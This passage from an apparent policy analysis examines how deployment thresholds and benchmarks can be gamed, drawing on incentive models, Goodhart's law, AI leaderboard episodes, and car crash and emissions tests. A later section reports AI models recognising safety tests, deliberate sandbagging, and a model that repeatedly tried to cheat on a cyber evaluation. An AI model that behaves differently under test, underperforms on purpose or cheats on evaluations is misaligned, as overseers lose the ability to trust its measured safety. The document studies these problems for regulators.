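Unlike a salaried worker, a developer receives no fixed wage for safety, and it has commercial reasons to prefer some safety work to other safety work. But it has motives that don't depend on the benchmark, such as its reputation, the risk of lawsuits and the concerns of its own staff. Those motives play the role of the fixed wage, and a strong reward for one score can pull effort away from the safety work they would otherwise support. How much pressure a regulator should apply on a measured hazard therefore depends partly on how badly it measures other hazards.

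### A developer with two hazards

Suppose a system poses two hazards, and each causes harm of 100/(1 + e) a year, where e is the effort the developer spends on reducing it. The benchmark measures only the first hazard, and the regulator permits deployment only if the harm from that hazard is 20 or less a year.

| Situation | Effort on measured hazard | Effort on unmeasured hazard | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
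| No rule, four units of effort | 2 | 2 | 33.3 + 33.3 = 66.7 |
| Rule, still four units | 4 | 0 | 20 + 100 = 120 |
| Rule, two more units for the unmeasured hazard | 4 | 2 | 20 + 33.3 = 53.3 |

Meeting the limit takes all four units of effort. The measured harm falls by 13.3, while the unmeasured harm rises by 66.7. With six units, the same rule makes the system safer than it was before.

The break-even point is the total effort at which the rule leaves overall harm unchanged. It solves

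20 + 100/(1 + x) = 66.7

where x is the effort left for the unmeasured hazard. The answer is x ≈ 1.14, for a total of about 5.14 units. So the developer has to increase its safety effort by more than a quarter before the rule does any good. A stricter limit raises the requirement. Getting the measured harm down to 10 takes nine units on its own, and the break-even total rises to about 9.8. A limit of 30, by contrast, would cost a developer with four units very little, because it would still have 1.67 left for the other hazard and total harm would be 67.5.

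Whether effort grows probably depends on how much time the developer has. A company can't train new biosecurity specialists in the month before a launch, but it can hire them over several years.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning to AI systems in training, whose tests also cover only some of what their designers want. They assume that a system has a fixed amount of effort, and that the evaluation drives its behaviour to a degree λ, between 0 and 1, while the designers' real goals drive the rest. They prove that the system puts less effort than it should into qualities that the evaluation leaves out, whatever the training method.

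The proof establishes that a distortion exists, but the distortion may be small. We can apply the paper's formula to the developer with two hazards by replacing the fixed limit with a reward that grows steadily as the measured harm falls. If λ is one half and the reward values the measured hazard correctly, the developer devotes about 2.5 units to the measured hazard and 1.5 to the other. Total harm is 68.7, slightly above the 66.7 of an even split. The much larger loss in the table comes from a demanding pass mark and a developer with no spare resources.

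Wang and Huang also argue that coverage shrinks as agents get more tools, because tools can interact. If every tool and every pair of tools needs its own test, an agent with 5 tools has 10 pairs and needs 15 tests, while an agent with 50 tools has 1,225 pairs and needs 1,275. Evaluators who can run only three tests per tool would cover everything in the first case and about 12 percent in the second. Real coverage may fall more slowly, since many pairs are harmless and one test can exercise several tools. Wang and Huang conclude that the distortion grows without limit, but this doesn't follow from their model, in which the weight on each untested quality stays the same however many there are.

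### When work on one hazard helps with another

In the two-hazard calculation, work on one hazard did nothing to reduce the other. Suppose instead that each unit spent on either hazard also counts as half a unit on the other. An even split of four units now gives a total harm of 50. If the developer puts all four into the measured hazard to meet the limit, the total is 53.3. The rule therefore adds 3.3 to total harm, whereas it added 53.3 when the hazards were unrelated. If every unit counted fully towards both hazards, the rule would not increase total harm.

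The same effect raised the best bonus from 5 to 15 in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula. Wang and Huang likewise find that overlap reduces neglect of unmeasured qualities, but only complete overlap eliminates it.

Overlap seems most likely between hazards that call for similar work. Training a model to recognise disguised requests for weapons may well help it recognise disguised requests for malware. It is less obvious why this training would stop an agent from exporting patient records during an ordinary task. Scores on agent-safety benchmarks typically have a low correlation with each other, while scores on closely related tests correlate more strongly. This fits the pattern, although it doesn't show that work on one hazard caused improvement on another.

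Work on one hazard can also make another worse, as in the studies that Eriksson and colleagues cite. If each unit of effort on one hazard cancelled a tenth of a unit on the other, the limit of 20 would raise total harm from about 71 to 187.

### Incentives at the line

A pass mark makes the reward for safety work very uneven. If the developer in the example puts 3.9 units of effort into the measured hazard, the measured harm is 20.4 and the developer can't sell its product. Another 0.1 units, for a total of 4, would give it access to the whole market. One more unit after that would reduce either the measured harm to 16.7 or the unmeasured harm from 100 to 50, but the regulator would reward neither.

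Economists call such a jump a notch. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that carmakers adjusted fuel-economy ratings just enough to qualify for better treatment under an American tax on inefficient cars and under mandatory labels. A regulator who sees many scores just above the threshold should therefore be careful about treating those systems as safer than the ones just below it.

A model right at the threshold can fail by chance, as in China's content test, so its developer has a reason to aim a point or two higher. Improving the model beyond that brings the developer no further benefit from the test.

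How a developer tries to reach a threshold depends partly on how far below it the developer starts. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models applicants who must reach a pass mark and can manipulate their score, really improve or do nothing. Manipulation takes less effort, but improvement tends to raise the score further. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a pass is worth 1 and effort is measured in the same units. Manipulation takes 0.1 and adds 0 to 10 points, while improvement takes 0.4 and adds 0 to 30, with every amount in each range equally likely.

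| Points below the mark | Expected gain from manipulating | Expected gain from improving | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.53 | Manipulate |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.33 | Improve |
| 20 | −0.10 | −0.07 | Do nothing |

An applicant just below the mark manipulates because a small gain is usually enough and takes little effort. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that an organisation that anticipates this will set a stricter mark, which makes improvement the better choice for more people. If the mark in the table rises by 5 points, an applicant who was 2 points short is now 7 short and does better by improving. But one who was 3 points above is now 2 below and has a reason to manipulate. They built the model for decisions such as lending, and it has only one quality to improve. A developer that responds to a stricter mark with honest work may still take that effort away from an unmeasured hazard.

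A stricter threshold also doesn't help if gaming raises every score as much as real work does and takes fewer resources at any distance from the threshold. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) makes the related point that an evaluator rewards effort only indirectly, through the features it can observe. Both gaming and real self-improvement can improve those features, so a rising score alone doesn't show which one the rule has encouraged.

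One advantage of giving no reward above the threshold is that developers can stop once they reach it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine that keeps optimising for an incomplete list of what its owner values. They prove that if the process converges, everything missing from the list ends up at its minimum, because the machine can trade any remaining amount of an unlisted good for more of a listed one. In their example, a website's recommendations have four good qualities that compete for limited space, so their squares can't add up to more than 100. With each quality at 5, the total is 20. If the machine maximises only two of them and the others fall to zero, those two reach 7.1 each and the total drops to 14.1.

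A developer that only has to reach a fixed mark has no reason to push its score further. By this reasoning, a threshold does less damage than a public ranking, where there is always a rival to overtake. The advantage disappears if the regulator keeps raising the same mark or if companies advertise their scores. Changing what the test measures, unlike raising the mark, can help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system's owner can gain overall by regularly updating the list of what is measured to reflect what has become scarce.

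### Formal versions of Goodhart's law

The two-hazard example concerns effort that moves elsewhere. A score can also separate from the very thing it is supposed to measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write this as

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G the true goal and ξ the gap between them. They ask what happens to G as one selects for higher and higher M. In the weak version of Goodhart's law, pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal. In the strong version, it harms the goal.

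The outcome depends on how quickly very large gaps between test score and true safety become rare. In a hypothetical example, a regulator tests 1,000 models whose true safety is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The test scores 990 of them correctly. The other 10 have memorised the answers and score 100 however safe they are.

| Pass mark | Honestly scored models that pass | Memorisers that pass | Average true safety of models that pass |
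|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 10 | 50 |
| 50 | 495 | 10 | 75 |
| 90 | 99 | 10 | 91 |
| 99 | about 10 | 10 | 75 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

The test is accurate for 99 percent of models, and raising the pass mark to 90 works very well. Above 90, raising it further removes safe models faster than memorisers. At 100, the regulator does no better than if it picked models at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for several kinds of gap. When the goal and the gap both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), huge gaps are so rare that a very high measure still indicates a very good result. The measure gradually becomes less useful for telling the top candidates apart, but the goal keeps rising. If the goal has a maximum and the gap has an exponential tail, which is somewhat thicker, the goal rises and then levels off, which is the weak version.

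The strong version appears when the gap follows a power law, so that enormous gaps are uncommon but do occur. If the goal has a maximum, its average rises at first as selection tightens, then falls back towards the average for all candidates, as in the table. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves more generally that if the gap is unrelated to the goal and has a sufficiently thicker tail, extreme selection on the measure leaves the goal's average no better than it was without selection.

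The result can be worse if large gaps are more common among bad candidates. This is plausible for AI tests, since a developer with a dangerous model has the most to gain from memorised answers. If the ten memorisers in the table had an average true safety of 10, a pass mark of 100 would select models far less safe than the average of 50 without a test. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average goal falls without limit as the measure rises, even though the gap averages zero at every level of the goal.

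Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine gaps that are related to the goal more closely. With normal distributions, this relationship makes little difference. Selecting on the measure still raises the goal as long as the goal varies more than the gap, a case they call benign. In their heavy-tailed example, the goal falls to its minimum. They call only this outcome "strong", so their strong version is more severe than the one in the 2024 paper.

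A high correlation between measure and goal protects less than one might expect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough guide to how selective one can safely be when the gap between the two has a thick-tailed distribution. With a correlation of 0.9, the narrowest safe selection is the top 49 percent of candidates. With 0.99, it is the top 14 percent, and safely selecting the top 1 percent takes a correlation of about 0.99995.

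The harm a system does can have a long tail even though its refusal rate, which can't exceed 100 percent, does not. If a model that scores 98 percent causes a catastrophe, the gap between its score and its true safety is enormous because its true safety is so low, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out in their discussion of AI.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers should therefore limit how far they optimise general-purpose systems. The table supports the first claim, because only someone who already knew the true safety of every model could work out that the best pass mark is about 90. They are less convincing when they treat the strong version as the likely default. They infer this from the lack of proof that the gap is harmless, but the results for normal distributions show that an unknown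 gap may do little damage. A regulator could get some evidence by giving passing models new questions, since memorisers would do much worse.

### When a weak standard backfires

A threshold can reduce safety even if the test is perfect and there is only one hazard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a game between a regulator, the creator of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts the model for one use. If the drug-trial company in the opening example had built its assistant on another company's model, it would be the specialist.

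The regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for the creator, the specialist or both. The two companies agree how to share the revenue. The creator then brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. Customers pay more for a safer product. In the simplest version, the profits are

creator's profit = δ × b₁ − b₀²
specialist's profit = (1 − δ) × b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²

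where b₀ is the safety of the creator's model, b₁ that of the final product and δ the creator's share of revenue. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. Either company can walk away if it would lose money. With revenue shared equally, the equations give these results:

| Minimum standard | Creator's model | Final product | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
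|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.80 for the specialist | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the creator, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25 to safety. If the specialist must reach 0.49, the creator can spend nothing on safety and leave it all to the specialist. The specialist can still make a tiny profit, so it complies, but it has no reason to exceed the minimum. The product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule.

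The loss is larger with a standard of 0.38. A standard below 0.375 changes nothing, because the creator earns more by contributing as before. A standard of 0.50 or above cannot backfire, because the final product must be at least as safe as it would have been without the standard. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form, some weak standard on the specialist alone backfires, provided both companies receive part of the revenue.

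The last row shows how regulation can help everyone. Each company pays the full cost of its safety work but receives only part of the extra revenue, so both do less than would be best for them jointly. They could promise each other to do more, but once the creator has done its part, the specialist would profit by doing less than it promised. Safety standards for both companies make the promises binding. Laufer and colleagues prove that slightly raising the required safety of both the creator's model and the final product, in the right proportion, leaves both companies better off. They also computed 49,686 cases of a version that includes performance as well as safety, and again found some where regulation backfired and some where both companies gained.

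The backfiring result depends on customers paying for safety. If they didn't, an unregulated product would have no safety investment to lose. The result also requires a creator that can foresee how the specialist will respond, which is easier to imagine with one large customer than with thousands of small ones. The model does not include hazards that the regulator does not measure. With a partial benchmark, the creator could cut its work on those hazards as well, and the standard would not require the specialist to replace that work.

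### What a threshold can add

The developer in the two-hazard example started with four units of effort, divided well between the hazards. Many developers may do less. One that puts no effort into either hazard causes harm of 200. If the rule makes it put in the four units needed to pass, total harm falls to 120, even though it still ignores the unmeasured hazard. The rule reduces harm for any developer that had been dividing less than about 1.3 units evenly between the two. A developer that can't meet the limit profitably has to stay out of the market, which eliminates its harm unless its customers turn to something worse.

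Work done to pass a test can also leave a company with skills and equipment that it uses elsewhere. People hired to measure cyber risk can notice other problems, and software built to run thousands of official tests can run other tests too. These benefits may take years to appear, while the loss from moving staff is immediate, so a rule could look harmful in its first year and useful in its fifth.

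Careful developers also have the strongest motives to keep working on unmeasured hazards, which in Wang and Huang's terms means a low λ. The two-hazard example makes the most pessimistic assumption about them, but even then the rule can reduce total harm when the market contains both careful and careless developers. Suppose the careless developer puts no effort into either hazard, the careful one divides four units evenly between them, and the rule leaves each with exactly four units on the measured hazard and none on the unmeasured one. The careless developer's harm falls by 80 and the careful one's rises by 53.3. If harm grows in proportion to the number of users, the rule reduces total harm unless the careful developer has more than one and a half times as many users as the careless one.

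## Evidence that developers and models perform to the test

A developer whose sales depend on a score has a reason to game it, but a regulator can't learn from theory how often developers do so or how much it matters. Most of the evidence comes from AI leaderboards, which have no legal force, and from car tests, which regulators and insurers have run for decades.

Few cases establish all three of the following: that someone raised a score, that real safety or quality did not rise to match, and that people were harmed as a result.

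| Case | Did the score rise? | Did real quality lag behind? | Did measurable harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the best of many privately tested chatbots | Yes, by a disputed amount | Partly | No evidence |
| Training on a leaderboard's own data | Yes | Yes, on other tasks | No evidence |
| Meta's specially tuned Llama 4 | Yes | Yes, in the version released to the public | No evidence |
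| Paid preparation for China's filing test | Probably | Unknown | No evidence |
| AI models that recognise a safety test | Possibly | Unknown | No evidence |
| Cars just above fuel-economy cut-offs | Yes, slightly | The real gain was tiny | Not measured |
| Cars strengthened on the crash-tested side | Yes | Yes, on the passenger's side | Not measured |
| Official carbon dioxide figures for European cars | Yes | Yes | Not measured |
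| Volkswagen's emissions software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these "battles" into a score for each model. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 percent of their battles, ignoring ties.

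Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined several sets of records covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers had tested several versions of a model privately and then published only the best score. In a sample of battles from early 2025, they traced 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 to Google, and none to academic laboratories.

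Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. If the errors follow a bell curve, then on average

best score = true score + c × s

where s is the standard deviation of the errors and c depends on the number of versions. It is about 0.6 for 2 versions, 1.5 for 10, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

How much this matters on the Arena is disputed. Singh and colleagues describe the result of their simulation inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. LMArena's analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough for a model to win only one or two more battles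 in a hundred.

The formula shows why the estimates are so far apart. A gain of 11 points from 50 versions implies an s of about 5 points, which could plausibly come from luck in the voting. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions implies an s of about 65, which is far too large to be luck. The versions would have to differ in quality, and a developer that published the best one would be giving users a model they really preferred.

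Singh and colleagues also tried the practice themselves. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly points out that the margins of error overlap, so this gap is ordinary noise, but a developer who may discard the lower score still benefits from it. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

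Luck affects a model's Arena score less as new visitors vote. LMArena also plans to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive, if the developer tested more than 10 versions at once. A fixed safety test has no such correction. In China's content test, a model that answers acceptably 88 percent of the time has a 2.7 percent chance of passing in one attempt. If a developer had 27 equally safe versions that made mistakes independently, the chance that at least one passed would be about 52 percent.

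Related versions make many of the same mistakes, so they have fewer chances of a lucky pass than independent versions would. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates that 27 related versions can be equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. The chance of at least one pass then falls to between roughly 13 and 41 percent, which is still much higher than the 2.7 percent chance for a single version.

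Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, chance could explain the higher model's lead even if nobody had tested versions privately. One of the other three leads is no longer convincing if the developer had three or more versions to choose from. Regulators should therefore consider chance before gaming when they try to explain a narrow lead.

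The clearest sign that a model's score can rise without a similar rise in quality comes from a training experiment by Singh and colleagues. They trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied how much of it came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70 percent lifted the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the Arena itself. But most safety benchmarks are also fixed sets of questions, so in this respect ArenaHard resembles them more than the Arena does.

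Neither side is neutral. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and LMArena was defending its own product.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on the Arena. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled the model experimental, but many users assumed it was the one they could download. The downloadable version behaved differently, and several older models, including GPT-4o, beat it when LMArena tested it.

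LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena was tightening its own rules (quoted in Willison, 2025).

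Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks and that "results were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder reports. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and was publicly critical of Meta, but the Arena battles had already shown that the ranked model was not the one Meta released.

The voters may well have preferred the experimental model, so its score wasn't necessarily wrong, but it was the score of a different product. A regulator would have the same problem if a developer submitted an unusually cautious version of a model and sold one that refused fewer requests.

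Both Arena cases concern rankings of capability and popularity rather than legal safety requirements, and no company needs an Arena score to sell a chatbot. A legal threshold for deployment would make a good score more valuable, but companies could also be fined for deception. The Arena cases can't show which effect would be stronger.

### Safety benchmarks

There is less direct evidence of gaming on safety benchmarks, perhaps because little has depended on them outside China. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) reports interviews with five people who build such benchmarks. Those working in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on red teaming, usage records and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. One participant said that a bad score had no clear consequences and that companies often publicised benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign".

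Five people are too few to represent an industry, and these five worked mainly on topics such as bias, toxicity and mental health, not weapons. But if their experience is typical, developers have had little reason to game these scores, so a clean record so far would be weak evidence of what they will do once a score decides whether they can sell a model. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model exceeded the limit on dishonesty that the company had set itself.

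Developers can tune a model to a public safety test with little effort, openly and without intending to deceive anyone. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) presents an academic method for stopping models from refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The paper describes training models on 250 such requests from a public set called XSTest, then using the same 250 as one of five tests of the result. The other four tests help check whether the improvement carries over to new requests, but a regulator who saw only the XSTest score would have no such check.

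Public test sets can also produce safety scores that are too high because, according to *Intent Laundering* (2026), they overuse telltale words that rarely appear in real attacks.

A developer could also raise a model's refusal score by making it refuse more of everything. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports an audit of 21 models, which found a correlation of −0.03 between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. With only 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.46 and 0.41, so more cautious models may be somewhat safer. But general caution evidently doesn't guarantee safety, since one model, Airavata, refused 40.7 percent of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7 percent of the harmful ones.

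With capability tests, developers can instead be tempted to make their models score low. Eriksson and colleagues describe "sandbagging", in which a developer deliberately understates what a model can do, for instance to avoid regulation. They also note that users of benchmarks rarely publish what others would need to repeat their tests, so outsiders would struggle to detect sandbagging.

### Test preparation in China

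Chinese developers need a safety score, and a market of specialised agencies has grown up to help them get it. These agencies work like test-preparation services for chatbots, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*.

For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a reporter posed as a student founder and contacted sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The sellers quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for help with filing a generative AI service, and claimed to know how officials review applications and why they reject them. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days and a full refund if the regulator rejected them, but left improving the model to the customer.

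Software companies also sell tools for the test. NSFOCUS, a security company, advertises a scanner with ready-made templates based on the national standard. A developer can use such a tool to find and correct dangerous outputs, or simply to keep trying until the score is high enough.

None of this shows that any particular model raised its score without becoming safer. Much of what the agencies sell is paperwork, which a small company may need even if its model is excellent. Some firms also go well beyond the official test. RealAI, for example, offers adversarial testing, monitoring after release and work on loss of control, according to ChinaTalk. Zhipu, a leading developer, says it uses NetEase's services to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release, though the filing rules don't require such tests.

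Some evidence suggests that Chinese models behave less safely outside the conditions of the official test. In the Wall Street Journal article *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, Woo (2025) cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who said that Chinese chatbots questioned in English can be easier to trick into giving dangerous information than American ones. American researchers also found that much of the censorship disappeared when they ran Chinese models on their own computers.

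We would expect this pattern if developers concentrated on passing a Chinese political test, but other explanations also fit. Companies may have less safety data in English, and they apply many of their filters outside the model, so downloaded copies lack them. A better study would compare models before and after preparation for the test, using both the official kinds of question and new ones. Outsiders don't have the scores needed for this comparison, because the regulator publishes only the names of services that pass.

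### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions the possibility in its written reasoning. This count misses cases in which the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it.

Claude models have voiced suspicions that they are being tested more often with successive releases. hugobowne's *Overview*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from a behavioural audit in April 2026. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced evaluation awareness significantly more often than earlier models. Sonnet 5 also did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on most measures of alignment.

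Mythos Preview likewise improved on nearly all of the audit's safety measures but commented about 30 percent more often than Claude Opus 4.6 on being tested, according to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight, including pre-deployment audits, could get worse as models become more capable.

Scores have therefore improved as models have become more aware of being tested. The newer models may behave better everywhere, or they may behave better partly because they suspect a test, and the scores alone can't show which. An honest developer can run the test properly, publish every result and still have measured how the model behaves when it thinks someone is checking.

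The possible error is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, f₁ its failure rate in those cases and f₀ its failure rate in the others. The overall failure rate is then

failure rate = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₀

Suppose a model fails 1 percent of the cases it classifies as likely tests and 20 percent of the rest. If it classifies 95 percent of test cases as likely tests, it fails about 2 percent of all test cases and looks very safe. If it classifies only 5 percent of cases in real use as likely tests, it fails about 19 percent of those cases overall.

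Awareness of being tested also makes a large test less informative. Out of 1,000 test cases, this model would treat only about 50 as real. Even if it never failed in those 50, its true failure rate when it suspects nothing could be as high as 6 percent. If it treated all 1,000 as real and never failed, that upper limit would be 0.3 percent. Adding more cases of the same kind would lower the limit only slowly, because 95 percent of them would be uninformative too.

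However, a model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily believe it is in one, or act differently because of it. Counts of comments about being tested also depend on how a model expresses itself. hugobowne reports that Anthropic attributed the rise in such comments between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview more to a growing number of refusals, and to how the model phrased them, than to a large change in how it reasoned about tests. Suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse, since a model that mistakes a real situation for a harmless exercise may be less careful.

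Deliberate underperformance would be a more serious problem for capability tests. AISI found in 2025 that some models could underperform on purpose when told to, but it had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

Models have, however, cheated to get higher scores. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its own evaluations and treats the number of attempts it found as a minimum. In one case, a setup error had made a cyber test impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so a trigger based on the score might be set off by a model that isn't capable enough to warrant it. The attempt to cheat is also a bad sign in itself, but a count of solved tasks would not reveal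 it.

### Cars and their tests

Cars offer better evidence, because governments and insurers have based financial incentives on how cars perform in tests for decades, and researchers can compare the test results with what happens on the road.

The American gas guzzler tax shows how precisely companies can target a threshold. The tax is $1,000 on a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and zero on one rated at 22.5. Sallee and Slemrod found adjustments that produce bunching, meaning that more cars are rated just above such cut-offs than just below them. R&D World explains that slight re-engineering can be enough to move a car over a cut-off. Over 12,000 miles a year, going from 22.4 to 22.5 saves about 2.4 gallons of fuel. The improvement in these cars may be real, but it is far smaller than the difference in tax suggests.

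Crash tests show what can happen when a hazard falls just outside the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, began crashing cars at 40 miles per hour into a barrier that overlapped only the outer quarter of the front, on the driver's side. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, repeated the test on the passenger's side with seven small SUVs, all with the top rating, "good", for the driver's side.

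IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one of the seven would have earned a "good" rating for the passenger's side. Three would have been "acceptable", two "marginal" and one "poor". In the worst performer, the Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's. In the Nissan Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar holding the door hinges tore off.

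A second test supports the explanation that carmakers were responding to incentives. IIHS also crashed two of the models on the passenger's side in an older test that covers 40 percent of the front, and found little difference from the driver's side. Many cars also undergo the older test in countries where the driver sits on the right, so their makers have a reason to strengthen both sides, whereas only IIHS ran the newer test. Two cars are too few to be conclusive, but one was the RAV4, which had done very badly in the newer test.

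Neither test shows that passengers became less safe. Carmakers may have improved the driver's side and left the passenger's side as it was, which would be less harmful than shifting protection from the passenger to the driver. IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly, because some cars carry only a driver.

In Europe, official fuel-use figures became less accurate across the whole car market. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official carbon dioxide figures with fuel records from about a million cars. Real emissions were about 9 percent above the official figures for new cars in 2001 and about 42 percent above them in 2015. Over the same period, the official average fell from roughly 170 to 120 grams per kilometre, or about 30 percent. Adjusted for the growing gap, real emissions fell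 only from about 185 to 170 grams, or 8 percent. Much of the gap came from carmakers using flexibility in the test rules, not from fraud.

Volkswagen installed software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution properly only during the test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of three diesel cars on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, from another manufacturer, generally stayed within the limit. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

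Researchers then estimated the harm. Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, modeled air pollution to estimate that the excess emissions would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States (plausible range 10 to 150). Alexander and Schwandt (2022), in *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health*, compared American counties as the cheating cars spread. For each additional cheating car per 1,000 cars, a measure of fine-particle pollution rose by 2.0 percent and the rate of low birth weight by 1.9 percent. Few studies of a gamed test come as close to measuring the harm to people, but the cars were not distributed at random, so something else may have changed in the same counties.

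Volkswagen's software resembles evaluation awareness, since a car or a model that behaves well only in a test passes it without being safe. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to deceive, which a law against fraud can deter. But a model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone wanting it to, and such a law can't deter that.

### Real improvements

Emissions limits also made the air cleaner, even by measurements that carmakers didn't control. In the United States, average carbon monoxide levels at outdoor monitoring stations fell by about three-quarters between 1990 and 2020. Cars are a major source of the gas, and strict limits had forced carmakers to fit better exhaust controls. After the Volkswagen scandal, the European Union added an emissions test on public roads, which new models had to pass from September 2017. The test first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the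 laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, then 1.43 times from 2020.

Crash tests improved cars as well. IIHS reports that by 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles since the driver's-side test began, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a "good" rating. IIHS also analyzed real accidents and found that drivers of cars rated "good" in the older frontal test were 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Careful drivers may be more likely to buy highly rated cars, which could explain part of the difference.

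IIHS responded to the weak passenger's side by testing it. From the 2018 model year, a car needed a "good" or "acceptable" result on that side to win the institute's top award, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that none of the midsize cars IIHS tested in 2017 had a "poor" or "marginal" structure on the passenger's side. These were not the small SUVs from the earlier study, so some of them may have had sound structures before IIHS began testing that side. The most urgent remaining need was for better airbags and seat belts to protect passengers' heads.

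## How financial regulators limit reliance on incomplete credit ratings

American insurers added a second crash test to address the gap in their first. Bank regulators also depend on an incomplete measure, the credit rating, but rather than change it, they have mostly limited how banks can use it.

### What a rating measures and what it omits

Three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, dominate the rating business. S&P's scale runs from AAA, the best grade, to D, which means the borrower has defaulted, or failed to pay what it owes. Investors call grades of BBB− and above "investment grade" and anything lower "speculative grade" or "junk".

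What a lender can expect to lose depends on two things:

expected loss = chance of default × share of the debt lost in a default

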